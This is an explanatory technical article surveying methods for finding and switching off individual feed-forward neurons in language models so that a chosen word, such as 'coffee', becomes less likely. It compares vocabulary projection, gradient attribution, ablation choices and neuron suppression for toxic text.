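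They therefore added a second condition, so that the neuron and token had to be each other's best match. They scored each pair by multiplying the neuron's lead over the second-best neuron for that token by the token's lead over the second-best token for that neuron. The highest-scoring pair was a neuron in layer 33 and the token "i". For all of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with predictions of its token. One of the five tokens was "an" without a leading space, and it was paired with a different neuron from " an". Someone trying to block both forms might therefore have to switch off both neurons.

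In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used the same dot product to find such neurons in three sizes of GPT-2 and two models from Pythia, a family of open research models. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers, where the best matches tend to be. Their examples include neurons for "only", "together", "number" and "as", and in smaller models for "day", "then" and "about". These are mostly very common words, so it is unclear how often a less common word like "coffee" has its own neuron.

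Several attention heads can activate one of these neurons, each in a different context. One head activated the "number" neuron in phrases such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases such as "passport number". Switching off that neuron could therefore help block both uses. Neo and colleagues tested the heads instead of the neurons, and found that switching off a head lowered the word's probability more in the contexts where that head activated the neuron. The drops were small compared with the original probabilities. They suggest that similar heads, or heads that take over after the ablation, may have compensated.

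### Neurons that can push either way

The procedure ranks neurons by the size of the score because the sign is unreliable, especially in newer models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can add its write vector in one context and subtract it in another. Its activation is the product of a gate term, which is rarely far below zero, and a linear term, which can take either sign. Reversing the signs of both the linear term's weights and the write vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but reverses all its static scores, so a positive score for "coffee" isn't evidence that the neuron usually promotes "coffee".

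Comparing a neuron's write vector with its input weights gives a better idea of the neuron's effect. Some neurons detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, while others remove the direction they detect. If "coffee" is already a likely prediction, the first kind would strengthen it and the second would weaken it.

Even this comparison can give the wrong answer. In *GLUScope*, which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. Its write vector closely matches "again", and its input weights led them to expect mostly positive activations. When they ran the model on 20 million tokens, at least 67.7 percent of the activations were negative, so the neuron usually made "again" less likely.

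The neuron did promote "again" in some places where the word was plausible, such as after "once". These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's activations elsewhere ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would have missed them. Switching the neuron off should lower the probability of "again" in these places but raise it slightly in most others, where the word is usually unlikely.

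### Splitting a write vector into channels

A polysemantic neuron's list of top tokens can be hard to read because it blends several groups of words. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions, called vocabulary channels, each with its own set of related words.

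The method relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values. With z for a token's score,

kurtosis = average over all tokens of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. A direction that strongly promotes a few tokens and barely affects the rest has a high kurtosis. To check that high kurtosis identifies directions with a single meaning, the team used write vectors that earlier researchers had linked to one concept each. Their median kurtosis was higher than that of 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

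ROTATE starts from the neuron's weight vector w and turns it into a new vector v of the same length, adjusting v step by step to maximise

λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + cosine similarity of v and w

The first term favours a small, distinct set of words, and the second keeps v close to the original neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Once the method has found a channel, it ignores the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times. If it didn't ignore those tokens, repeated searches would mostly find the same channel. The method also excludes "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the model's training data and whose vectors can have extreme lengths. Such tokens can distort an ordinary dot-product ranking too.

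One of the team's examples is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. It activates positively on technical text about signs and comparisons, where it promotes "negative" and "positive". It activates negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes three other groups of words: "wasn't", "weren't" and "didn't"; "until" and its equivalents in other languages; and "wait" and "waiting". To block "wasn't", a researcher could in principle remove only the channel for the first of these groups from the write vector and leave the rest of the neuron working.

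To test this, the researchers used the model to translate the neuron's write vector into words. They wrote a prompt that repeated each of several items, such as "cat" followed by "cat". They then replaced the last item with the write vector, scaled up to the size of a normal token vector, and let the model continue. About 18 percent of the tokens it produced were among the top 50 for the "wasn't" channel. That share fell to about 2 percent when they removed the channel from the write vector, but stayed near 18 percent when they removed an unrelated channel instead.

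The results were similar for random neurons from two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a channel reduced its own words by 87 to 90 percent on average, while removing a different channel increased them by 14 to 24 percent, with wide variation between cases.

These figures come from decoding the write vector in isolation, inserted before the first layer as if it were a word in the prompt. In ordinary generation, neuron 9005 adds its output at layer 18, in an amount that depends on the text, alongside thousands of other neurons and many attention heads that may also promote "wasn't". Avrahamy and colleagues did not measure whether the model would write "wasn't" less often in normal text, so the figures are not blocking rates.

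Splitting a write vector also does not change the neuron's direct effect on a word, which still depends on the dot product with the whole vector. In a check on 20 neurons, 97 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the original vector's list, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. The team takes this as evidence that channels reveal words an ordinary projection misses. But the whole vector does not particularly promote a token in the middle of its list. The check used gate vectors, which help determine when a neuron fires. If write vectors are similar, a neuron barely promotes many of the words in its channels directly.

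### What the ranking is good for

The ranking is most useful as a shortlist. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing for causal effects usually takes a separate run of the model for each component, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Ranking them all by static score takes seconds and needs no example texts, so it can find neurons for contexts that the researcher didn't think of. ROTATE needs no texts either, but it took 6.7 hours on a high-end GPU to process one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so it is better suited to examining neurons already on the shortlist.

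The ranking's main weakness is that it measures only direct effects. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons that turn attention heads off by making them attend to the first token of the text. A head may copy almost nothing from that token, so its output shrinks. If a head supplies the information that leads to "coffee", a neuron that controls the head could strongly affect whether the model writes "coffee" without having the word near the top of its list.

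Early layers are a particular problem for vocabulary projection, which assumes that a vector inside the model uses the same directions as the unembedding matrix. This is often less true far from the output. Avrahamy and colleagues checked whether descriptions of a neuron's input channels predicted what would activate it. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 50 percent of the descriptions passed in layers 4 and 8, compared with 71 percent in layer 18. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the rate was 43 to 47 percent at every depth they tried.

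Projections can be hard to read even in later layers. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) projected vectors for different emotions from layer 31 of a Gemma model. The top tokens for "proud" all fit, including "proudly" and "beaming", but those for "inspired" included "neglected" and "dusty". These mismatches were easy to spot because the emotions were known, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar neuron might base a wrong label on such words.

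Even if a neuron is labeled correctly, the model may not need it to write the word. Miller and Neo acknowledged that attention heads or a group of weaker neurons could also produce the word. A researcher can check this only by running the model.

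## Finding neurons by running the model

Researchers have four main ways to rank neurons by running the model on text: comparing activations on texts with and without the chosen word, estimating each neuron's effect from gradients, switching neurons off one at a time, and training a small set of switches. Some of these methods need far more computation than others. The table gives rough figures for applying each one to GPT-2 Large, which has about 184,000 feed-forward neurons, with 100 prompts that usually lead the model to write "coffee".

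| Procedure | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Comparing activations | 200 (100 texts with the word and 100 without) |
| Gradient times activation | 100, each with a backward pass |
| Integrated gradients with ten steps | 1,000, each with a backward pass |
| Switching off every neuron in turn | 18.4 million |
| Learning a set in 50 training steps | 5,000 per attempt, each with a backward pass |

A single backward pass works from the output back towards the input and computes how sensitive the output is to every activation. It takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary run.

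### Comparing activations

The cheapest procedure is to collect texts that contain the word and similar texts that don't, record every neuron's activation on both, and look for large differences. A common measure is Cohen's d:

d = (average activation with the word − average activation without it) / (standard deviation within the groups)

If a neuron averages 1.8 on the coffee texts and 0.6 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.8, then d is 1.5.

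The two groups of texts have to match closely apart from the chosen word. If the coffee texts are café reviews and the others are news reports, the comparison will mostly find neurons that respond to reviews. Replacing "coffee" with "tea" in the same sentences works better. Testing all 184,000 neurons also produces false positives, because about 9,200 would pass a significance test at the usual 5 percent level by chance alone.

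The position in the text where the researcher measures the activations also matters. A neuron can directly raise the probability of "coffee" only at the position just before the word, where the model is predicting it. At the position of "coffee" itself, the model is already predicting what comes next. An average over the whole text mixes these positions with many others where "coffee" was never likely.

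Even when measured in the right place, an activation doesn't show which words the neuron promotes. Multiplying the activation by the neuron's static score for a word gives the neuron's direct effect on that word. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), a paper on editing the facts stored in models, ranks neurons this way, using their activations at the last token of the prompt. One run of the model is enough to score every neuron. Because the activation's sign is known, the score also shows whether a gated neuron promotes or suppresses the word. But it leaves out every effect that passes through later layers.

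### Neurons that fire on a word without promoting it

The main problem with comparing activations is that a neuron may fire on a word without promoting it. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found thousands of neurons that fire on particular words in the OPT models, an open family from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 5 million tokens and looked for "token detectors" in the first half of the layers. Each token detector could have at most five tokens. It had to fire at least 95 percent of the times one of them appeared, and they had to account for at least 95 percent of its activations.

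The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which responded to several forms of one word. One detector fired on "weather" and "Weather", each with and without a leading space. Its write vector suppressed "weather" and promoted "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow it. Over 80 percent of the token detectors had write vectors that pointed away from the tokens that triggered them.

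A comparison of texts with and without "weather" would rank this neuron highly, but switching it off might make the word more likely, though probably only slightly. The neuron fires after the model reads "weather", so its direct effect is to make "weather weather" less likely, and the model would rarely write that anyway. Switching it off would probably do little to prevent the first "weather" and might disturb the word after it. Voita and colleagues based their finding on vocabulary projections and didn't ablate the neurons. Their examples also come from early layers, where projections are less reliable.

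*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) includes ablations of a group of six neurons that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. Removing the six changed the probability of the model's top prediction, which had averaged 0.57, by an average of 0.42. Keeping only these six, plus four neurons that are always active, out of 86,016 in the same layers changed it by just 0.08. The six neurons act one token too late to block "an", unlike the GPT-2 neuron that Miller and Neo found, which is active just before the word. A researcher could easily choose the six by mistake because they are so closely tied to "an".

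The same study found two neurons in layer 29 that suppress "fractions". Switching off both neurons raised the probability of "fractions" after the words "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74. This multiplied the odds by about 11, an effect as large as the coffee neuron's in the earlier illustration, but in the opposite direction.

Gerstner and Schütze describe some gated neurons in which one set of input weights detects a direction and an unrelated signal determines whether the neuron removes it. When that signal is weakly negative, the neuron slightly strengthens the direction instead. A researcher therefore has to measure such a neuron's effect in the contexts where the word might appear.

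The same difficulty arises in research on toxic language. Several methods, including AurA, rank neurons by how well their activations separate toxic from harmless text, then weaken or switch off the highest-ranked ones. In *Redefining Experts* (2025), Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue that these methods fail to distinguish neurons that detect toxicity from neurons that generate it. In their view, suppressing the detectors damages both the model's command of language and its ability to recognise toxicity.

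They also found that few neurons are good detectors of toxic text. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a neuron's activation is higher on a randomly chosen toxic text than on a randomly chosen harmless one. An uninformative neuron scores 0.5, and earlier work had counted any neuron above 0.5 as an expert. In a Llama 3.1 model, 18.6 percent of neurons scored above 0.5, but only 7.1 percent above 0.55.

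These figures don't show that detection and generation depend on different neurons. A neuron could have an AUROC near 0.5 over whole texts and still strongly promote a swear word in the few places where one is likely. Shaik and colleagues also didn't identify individual neurons that drive generation, since their method changes the unembedding matrix. The token detectors in OPT and the "fractions" neurons are better evidence that detection and generation depend on different neurons.

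### Gradient scores

A gradient score estimates how much switching off a neuron would change the output, including through later layers. The researcher first chooses an outcome F, such as the logit of "coffee" minus the logit of "tea", and then runs the model and makes a backward pass. For each neuron,

score = (activation − baseline) × (rate at which F changes with the activation)

The baseline is the value an ablation would substitute for the neuron's activation, such as zero or the neuron's average. For example, if the activation is 3.0, the baseline is zero, and F rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the score predicts that switching off the neuron would lower F by 1.5. One backward pass scores every neuron at every position.

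The prediction assumes that the rate stays the same down to the baseline. Suppose F is the probability of "coffee", which is currently 0.99, and a neuron adds 2.4 to the word's logit. At 0.99, the probability changes by about 0.01 for each unit of logit, so the score predicts a drop of 0.024. The true drop, from 0.99 to 0.90, is almost four times as large. Using logits instead of probabilities avoids this error at the output, but similar errors occur inside the model.

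Integrated gradients reduces the error by measuring the rate at several points between the baseline and the actual activation:

score = (activation − baseline) × (average rate over those points)

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses this method to find neurons behind factual answers, with the probability of the correct answer as F. In the coffee example, enough points would give the true drop of 0.09. The method is exact when only one neuron's activation changes, but then every neuron needs its own runs. Researchers usually change many activations together to save time, which makes the scores approximate again.

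Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass, but it simplifies the model during that pass. Arora and colleagues used a version called RelP in their study of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP holds fixed the divisor in each normalisation step, part of each neuron's activation function, and the attention weights. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals together. These changes affect only the estimate of each neuron's contribution, not the model's predictions. But because the attention weights are fixed, the estimate leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends.

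The team tested the chosen neurons in two ways. They first kept those neurons and held all the others at their average activations, to see whether the model still preferred the correct verb form. Then they ablated the chosen neurons and kept the others, which is closer to blocking a word. With D for the gap between the logits of the two verb forms, the second measure is

completeness = (D with the chosen neurons ablated − D with all neurons ablated) / (D in the full model − D with all neurons ablated)

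A value of 0 means that ablating the chosen neurons removed as much of the preference as ablating every neuron. With about 200 neurons chosen by RelP, results on both tests were nearly perfect. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, despite using one backward pass instead of ten. However, the test sentences followed fixed templates, and the model only had to choose between two forms of a verb, whereas blocking a word means making it less likely than every possible alternative.

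### A neuron that turns capitals into states

Arora and colleagues also applied RelP to 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly informative. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

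They then took the highest-scoring neuron from the group for saying a capital and, on all 50 questions, multiplied its activation by factors from 0 (which switches the neuron off) to 2. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

A single neuron can therefore strongly influence which word the model writes. But this one affects the names of capitals in general, so it would be a poor choice for blocking only "Austin". The group for saying "Austin", three neurons in layers 30 and 31, might be a better target. Changing their activations also changed the model's answer to the Dallas question. One of the three has the description "words ending in 'un'", though, which suggests that it promotes other words too.

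### What gradients miss

*AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons gradient scores can miss neurons that matter. First, when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect the head. Second, when a component has large positive and negative effects that cancel, a small error in the estimate can make its score misleadingly low. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly to fix the first problem. For the second, it proposes dropping random parts of the backward pass so that the effects no longer cancel.

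The paper also suggests a check that would suit a search for the neurons responsible for a word. The researcher sets aside the highest-scoring components, then intervenes on random subsets of the rest. If one of these subsets has a large effect, the scoring has missed components that matter.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a way to find and correct unreliable scores. It estimates a score for every component using little compute, then recomputes only the estimates that look unreliable, correcting for how the gradient changes. The procedure is designed for attention heads, so it is unclear how much it would help with individual neurons.

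### Switching neurons off one at a time

The most direct test is to switch off a neuron, run the model again and see how much less likely the word becomes:

effect of neuron i = log P(word) − log P(word with neuron i off)

A positive average over the prompts means that the neuron promotes the word. This method measures all of the neuron's direct and indirect effects without approximation, but testing every neuron in GPT-2 Large on 100 prompts takes 18.4 million runs, or about two days at 100 runs a second. A shortlist of 200 neurons would take less than four minutes, so it makes sense to use a faster method first and keep this one for checking the results.

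Because of self-repair, testing neurons one at a time can miss neurons that compensate for each other. If a second "coffee" neuron becomes more active whenever the first is off, the first scores near zero, even if switching off both would block the word.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, reduced the cost by testing each neuron once for a whole concept instead of once for every sentence. They looked for neurons behind hate speech in GPT-2 Large:

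1. They ran 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments through the model and averaged its final-layer vectors over all tokens and comments. The result was the "concept vector".
2. They made a list of target words for the concept and looked up their tokens.
3. They fed the concept vector into the model as if it were the vector for a single input token.
4. They switched off one neuron, took the residual stream straight after that neuron's layer, and converted it to token probabilities, skipping all later layers.
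5. They scored the neuron with the formula below, repeated the test for every other neuron, and kept the ten with the highest scores.

score = sum over target tokens of |log P(token with the neuron off) − log P(token)|

The vertical bars mean the score ignores the direction of the change. If switching off one neuron lowers a target word's log-probability by 1.6 and switching off another raises it by 1.6, both neurons get the same score. To block a word, a researcher should remove the bars and choose the neurons with the most negative totals. Another weakness is that the method skips the later layers, so the score captures only direct effects, even though the model has to run again for every neuron.

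To test the ten neurons, the team switched them off and measured the probability the model gave to the last token of each of ten hateful sentences. The average was about 0.000005. It was 0.10 when they switched off neurons chosen by an earlier method that works from single sentences, and 0.99 when they switched off the ten neurons with the longest write vectors.

The figures suggest that switching off the ten neurons damaged GPT-2 Large more generally, although Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the neurons are strongly associated with hate speech. A model guessing at random would give each token in GPT-2's vocabulary a probability of about 0.00002. With the neurons off, GPT-2 Large did worse than that on every sentence, as one would expect if it could no longer predict text at all. The hate-speech test included no harmless sentences, which would have shown whether the damage was general,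 and the last token of a hateful sentence need not be a hateful word.

NEAT's results for gendered words are more convincing, partly because the score for male neurons subtracts the effect on female words, and vice versa. Switching off eleven male neurons lowered the model's accuracy at identifying men in short biographies from 98 to 5 percent and raised its accuracy for women from 95 to 99 percent. But the test compared only the total probabilities of masculine and feminine words, so it doesn't show how often the model would still write "he".

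### Learning a set of neurons

Scores for single neurons don't show how neurons work together. An alternative is to treat the choice of the whole set as a training problem. To block a word, a researcher could look for at most n neurons that, when off, minimise

log P(word) + λ × (change in the model's predictions on other text)

The constant λ determines how much damage to other text is acceptable. Without the second term, a set of neurons would count as a success even if switching them off wrecked the model completely.

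There are far too many possible sets of neurons to try them all. One approach is to give each neuron an adjustable switch between 0 and 1 and train all the switches together, with a penalty that keeps the set small. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes earlier tests of several methods on passages that models had memorised. One method of this type, Hard Concrete, was promising at locating the neurons involved, but removing the neurons that the tested methods found often also affected the model's memory of other passages.

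Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used optimisation to make models perform tasks, such as translating English words into French. Their "neurons" are entries in the outputs of attention heads. They added to the neurons' activations instead of switching the neurons off, so their results are useful for comparing ways of choosing neurons but don't show how well the method would block a word.

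The method first compares each neuron's average activation on prompts where the model performs the task with its average on prompts where the model doesn't. It multiplies the difference by a gradient to predict the effect of adding that difference to the activation, and selects the n neurons with the largest predicted effects. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts which neurons to change and by how much for up to 50 steps, measuring the effects again at each step with the current changes in place.

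Changing between 4 and 32 neurons was enough to make the models perform a range of tasks. With 64 neurons, average accuracy was 86 to 98 percent, depending on the model and the type of task. When the team used the initial ranking without refining it, average accuracy was only 53 to 74 percent.

In the translation task, the initial ranking had the direction wrong for some of the 16 neurons with the highest predicted effects. Changing these neurons individually lowered the logit of the correct word. The best change to one neuron also depended on how much the team changed another neuron in a different layer. Anyone using gradient scores to block a word should therefore ablate each shortlisted neuron individually to check its direction, and then test the whole set together.

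A second experiment suggests that a learned set might not be specific to one word. Ernst and colleagues trained sets of 256 neurons to make Gemma 2 9B include particular concepts in its answers. Across 150 varied concepts, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80 percent of the sets. If a set trained to block "coffee" included such neurons, switching them off would probably affect many other words.

### Testing the rankings

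Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of ranking neurons in five models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. They count any single output of a weight matrix inside a layer as a neuron, including outputs in attention blocks. For each ranking, they set the lowest-ranked 30 percent of neurons to zero and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. If the ranking is good, this should do little damage. They also tested whether a ranking made from 8 text samples agreed with one made from 128. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

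| Ranking method | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights times size of inputs | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Last two methods combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at identifying neurons the model could do without. Finding the same neurons again on new texts is therefore poor evidence that they cause the model to produce a word.

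The pattern was similar in the other models. With integrated gradients, relevance propagation or the two combined, perplexity was between 66 and 993, while with the other methods it never fell below 48,000. Relevance propagation did less damage than integrated gradients in the two smallest models and more in the other three.

These tests measured how much neurons matter for predicting text in general. The average-activation method did not compare texts with and without a particular word, so a careful comparison might do better. Removing 30 percent of a model's neurons is also much more drastic than switching off a few dozen. In the smallest model, it raised perplexity from 16.5 to 149 even with the best ranking.

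In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared neuron activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on GPT-4's imitations of it, then tested the chosen neurons by ablation. In eight late layers of GPT-2 Medium, 27,122 of the 32,768 neurons had significantly different activations on the two kinds of text, so testing for statistical significance barely narrowed the search.

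Switching off 50 of the most strongly differing neurons in one layer raised a style score from 0.793 to 0.997. The score should have fallen if those neurons produced literary prose. When Enkhbayar switched off the top ten one at a time, the score fell for four of them but rose by 8.8 percent on average.

The study is a useful warning, but its evidence is weak. The score combined only the share of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, so it could have risen even if the writing got worse. The study used only three prompts, and the results were erratic. Switching off five neurons lowered the score by 8 percent, while switching off ten raised it by 10.8 percent. The largest effect size is 1.4 in the text but 3.12 in the tables. The ranking also used the size of each difference but not its sign, so some of the 50 neurons may have been more active on the imitations than on Melville.

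## Switching the neurons off during generation

Once a researcher has a list of neurons, switching them off takes only a few lines of code. It is harder to decide what value should replace each activation and at which positions in the text to replace it.

### The algorithm

In each feed-forward block, the program changes the activations after the block computes them and before the block multiplies them by its output matrix, whose columns are the neurons' write vectors.

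```
text = tokens of the prompt
repeat until the model ends the text or reaches the length limit:
    for each layer:
        add the attention block's output to the residual stream
        m = activations of the feed-forward block
        for each chosen neuron i in this layer:
            m[i] = replacement value
        add (output matrix × m) to the residual stream
    compute the logits at the last position
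    choose the next token and append it to text
```

Most programs store what the attention blocks need from earlier positions, so after the first pass they process only the newest token. Storing this information doesn't affect the result as long as the neurons are also switched off during the first pass, which covers the whole prompt.

### Editing the weights instead

If the replacement value is always zero, the researcher can delete the neuron from the model. Setting a neuron's activation m₂ to zero and setting every entry of its write vector v₂ to zero both remove the term m₂v₂ from the block's output. The edited model runs at normal speed in any software. (Some programs store the matrix on its side, in which case v₂ is a row.)

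Other fixed changes also work as permanent edits. Multiplying v₂ by 0.3 has the same effect as multiplying the activation by 0.3. To hold the activation at a constant c, the researcher deletes the column and adds c × v₂ to the block's bias, a fixed vector that the block adds to its output. In models without this bias, such as Llama, the researcher has to add one.

Switching a neuron off only under certain conditions requires intervening during generation. For example, the neuron might be switched off only in the model's answer, only when its activation exceeds 2, or only for users who asked not to see the word.

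A permanent edit also switches off the same neurons for every text, although the neurons that matter vary from text to text. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. For each example, they listed the 10 percent of neurons with the highest attribution scores. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's lists typically made up only about 4 percent of any one list. On most tasks, setting these shared neurons to zero still lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of random ones. A fixed list can therefore have a large effect while missing most of the neurons involved in a particular text.

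### Leaving the prompt untouched

Changing activations only at the positions of new tokens does not affect the first new token, because the model predicts it at the last position of the prompt. If the prompt is "Every morning she drinks a cup of", the model will still write "coffee". The intervention therefore has to include at least the last token of the prompt.

Even then, the neurons' output at earlier prompt positions remains, and attention heads in later layers can still copy it forward. This matters most for neurons in early layers, which often affect a prediction from an earlier position.

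Switching the neurons off throughout the prompt closes that route, but it may also make the model worse at understanding the prompt, because some neurons that promote "coffee" may also help it process a question about coffee. It is sensible to start with the last prompt token and all new tokens, and to include the rest of the prompt only if the word still appears too often. A permanent edit affects every position, so it doesn't allow this choice.

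### Why zero is not always neutral

Some neurons are rarely near zero. If a neuron's activation is about 2.0 in almost all text, it adds a roughly constant vector to the residual stream, about 2.0 times its write vector. Training adjusted the later layers with this contribution in place, so setting the neuron to zero disturbs text that has nothing to do with the target word.

Suppose the coffee neuron from the earlier illustration has an activation of 3.0 where "coffee" is likely and 2.0 elsewhere, and that each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the logit for "coffee".

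| Replacement | Change in logit where "coffee" is likely | Probability of "coffee" (0.60 before) | Change in logit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual value, 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Half the activation | −1.2 | 0.31 | −0.8 |
| Zero | −2.4 | 0.12 | −1.6 |
| −1 | −3.2 | 0.06 | −2.4 |

Substituting the neuron's usual value removes only what the neuron adds in this particular context, so it is a better test of whether the neuron responds to the context. Setting the neuron to zero is better at blocking the word. The last column shows the side effects, which arise because the neuron's write vector also affects many other words.

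The choice matters much less for a neuron that is inactive in most text. GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so such a neuron's average is close to zero.

Researchers have tried several alternatives to zero:

- *Mean ablation* uses the neuron's average activation over a set of texts.
- *Resample ablation* uses its activation on another, randomly chosen text. If the other text is a matched one, such as the same sentence about tea, the method is called *counterfactual ablation*.
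- *Peak ablation* uses the neuron's most common activation, as an estimate of its resting value.
- *Optimal ablation* uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least.

A neuron's average value can be far from its most common value. For example, a neuron that is 0 in 90 percent of positions and 10 in the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a prediction. *Deletion* removes information that the model was using. *Spoofing* adds misleading information, by making the text look like a different text or by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. A researcher who wants to know how much a neuron matters should measure only deletion. Their method therefore searches for the constant

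a* = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the model's predictions with the neuron held at a and its original predictions

The search starts from the mean and uses gradients to improve the constant a step by step. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, a*, because a randomly drawn replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*.

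### What the comparisons found

Li and Janson compared the methods on whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small, using sentences for the model to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of a component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from spoofing. Single neurons may behave differently, since replacing a whole block is a much larger disturbance than replacing one neuron.

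Optimal ablation replaces a neuron's activation with the constant that best preserves the model's predictions. On texts about coffee, that constant keeps "coffee" likely, which is a problem if the goal is to block the word. A researcher could instead fit the constant on unrelated text to limit side effects, then check whether it also blocks the word.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation after finding that some neurons' activations cluster away from zero. They chose neurons inside attention blocks at random, so their results measure only the general damage each method does. When they replaced the activations of half of these neurons in Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 with peak values, 49.7 with means and 48.0 with zeros. Resampling was far worse, at 18 to 27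 percent. But in an image model, peak values, means and zeros worked about equally well, and in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zeros did better than peak values once 90 percent of the neurons were ablated.

The most relevant comparison is in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), and used feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They found the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each of 46 tasks, replaced their activations, and measured accuracy on other tasks of the same type. Replacing activations with zeros lowered accuracy more than replacing them with means on language tasks (8.5 points versus 6.2), but less on formal reasoning (6.2 versus 8.0). Accuracy fell much more when the replacements came from a matched input with a different answer, by 19.6 points on language and 32.9 on formal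 reasoning.

Han and colleagues explain that activations from a matched input actively mislead the model. Their selection method also gave this replacement an advantage, because it ranked neurons by the predicted effect of that exact substitution. Misleading the model might be useful for blocking a word. For example, activations from a sentence about tea could push the model towards "tea", but someone would have to supply a suitable sentence for every context.

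Other studies also found little difference between zeros and means. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on grade-school maths problems by 40.6 percent with zeros and 36.3 percent with means, a difference within the variation between runs. Li and Subramani reached the same main conclusions with both methods.

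Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, offer an explanation for when zeroing units and setting them to their means give similar results. In seven models, they ablated units of the residual stream that responded to 67 grammatical patterns, such as subject–verb agreement. In five of the models, the units' average activations were almost exactly zero, and the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.99 or higher. In GPT-2 XL, where many averages were not near zero, the correlation was only 0.54. In the control, zeroing random units lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average, but setting random units to their means lowered it by 5.8, close to the 7.9 points for the chosen units.

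Studies disagree about whether zero ablation or mean ablation gives more stable results. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ablated neurons in models that score chatbot answers. They chose zero ablation because the effects of mean ablation varied much more from model to model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports the opposite for attention heads in small Llama models, where zero ablation was harsher and gave more variable results. Since neither method is reliably better, a researcher should measure the average activation of each chosen neuron. The two methods are nearly identical if that average is near zero; otherwise, the researcher should test both.

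### Turning neurons down

A neuron can be turned down instead of switched off completely. AurA, the best-known method of partial suppression, does this to neurons associated with toxic language. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues developed it at Apple (*Whispering Experts*, 2024) after finding that zeroing such neurons worked only when they carefully chose how many to zero.

They ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and recorded each neuron's highest response to each comment. By "neuron" they meant any output of a linear layer in a feed-forward block, before the activation function. They then computed each neuron's AUROC, the measure of how well it separates toxic from harmless text. AurA multiplies the response of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

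α = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90 percent of its response, one with 0.75 keeps half, and one with 0.9 keeps 20 percent. A perfect detector would be switched off. Because α is fixed for each neuron, the team could build the change into the weights.

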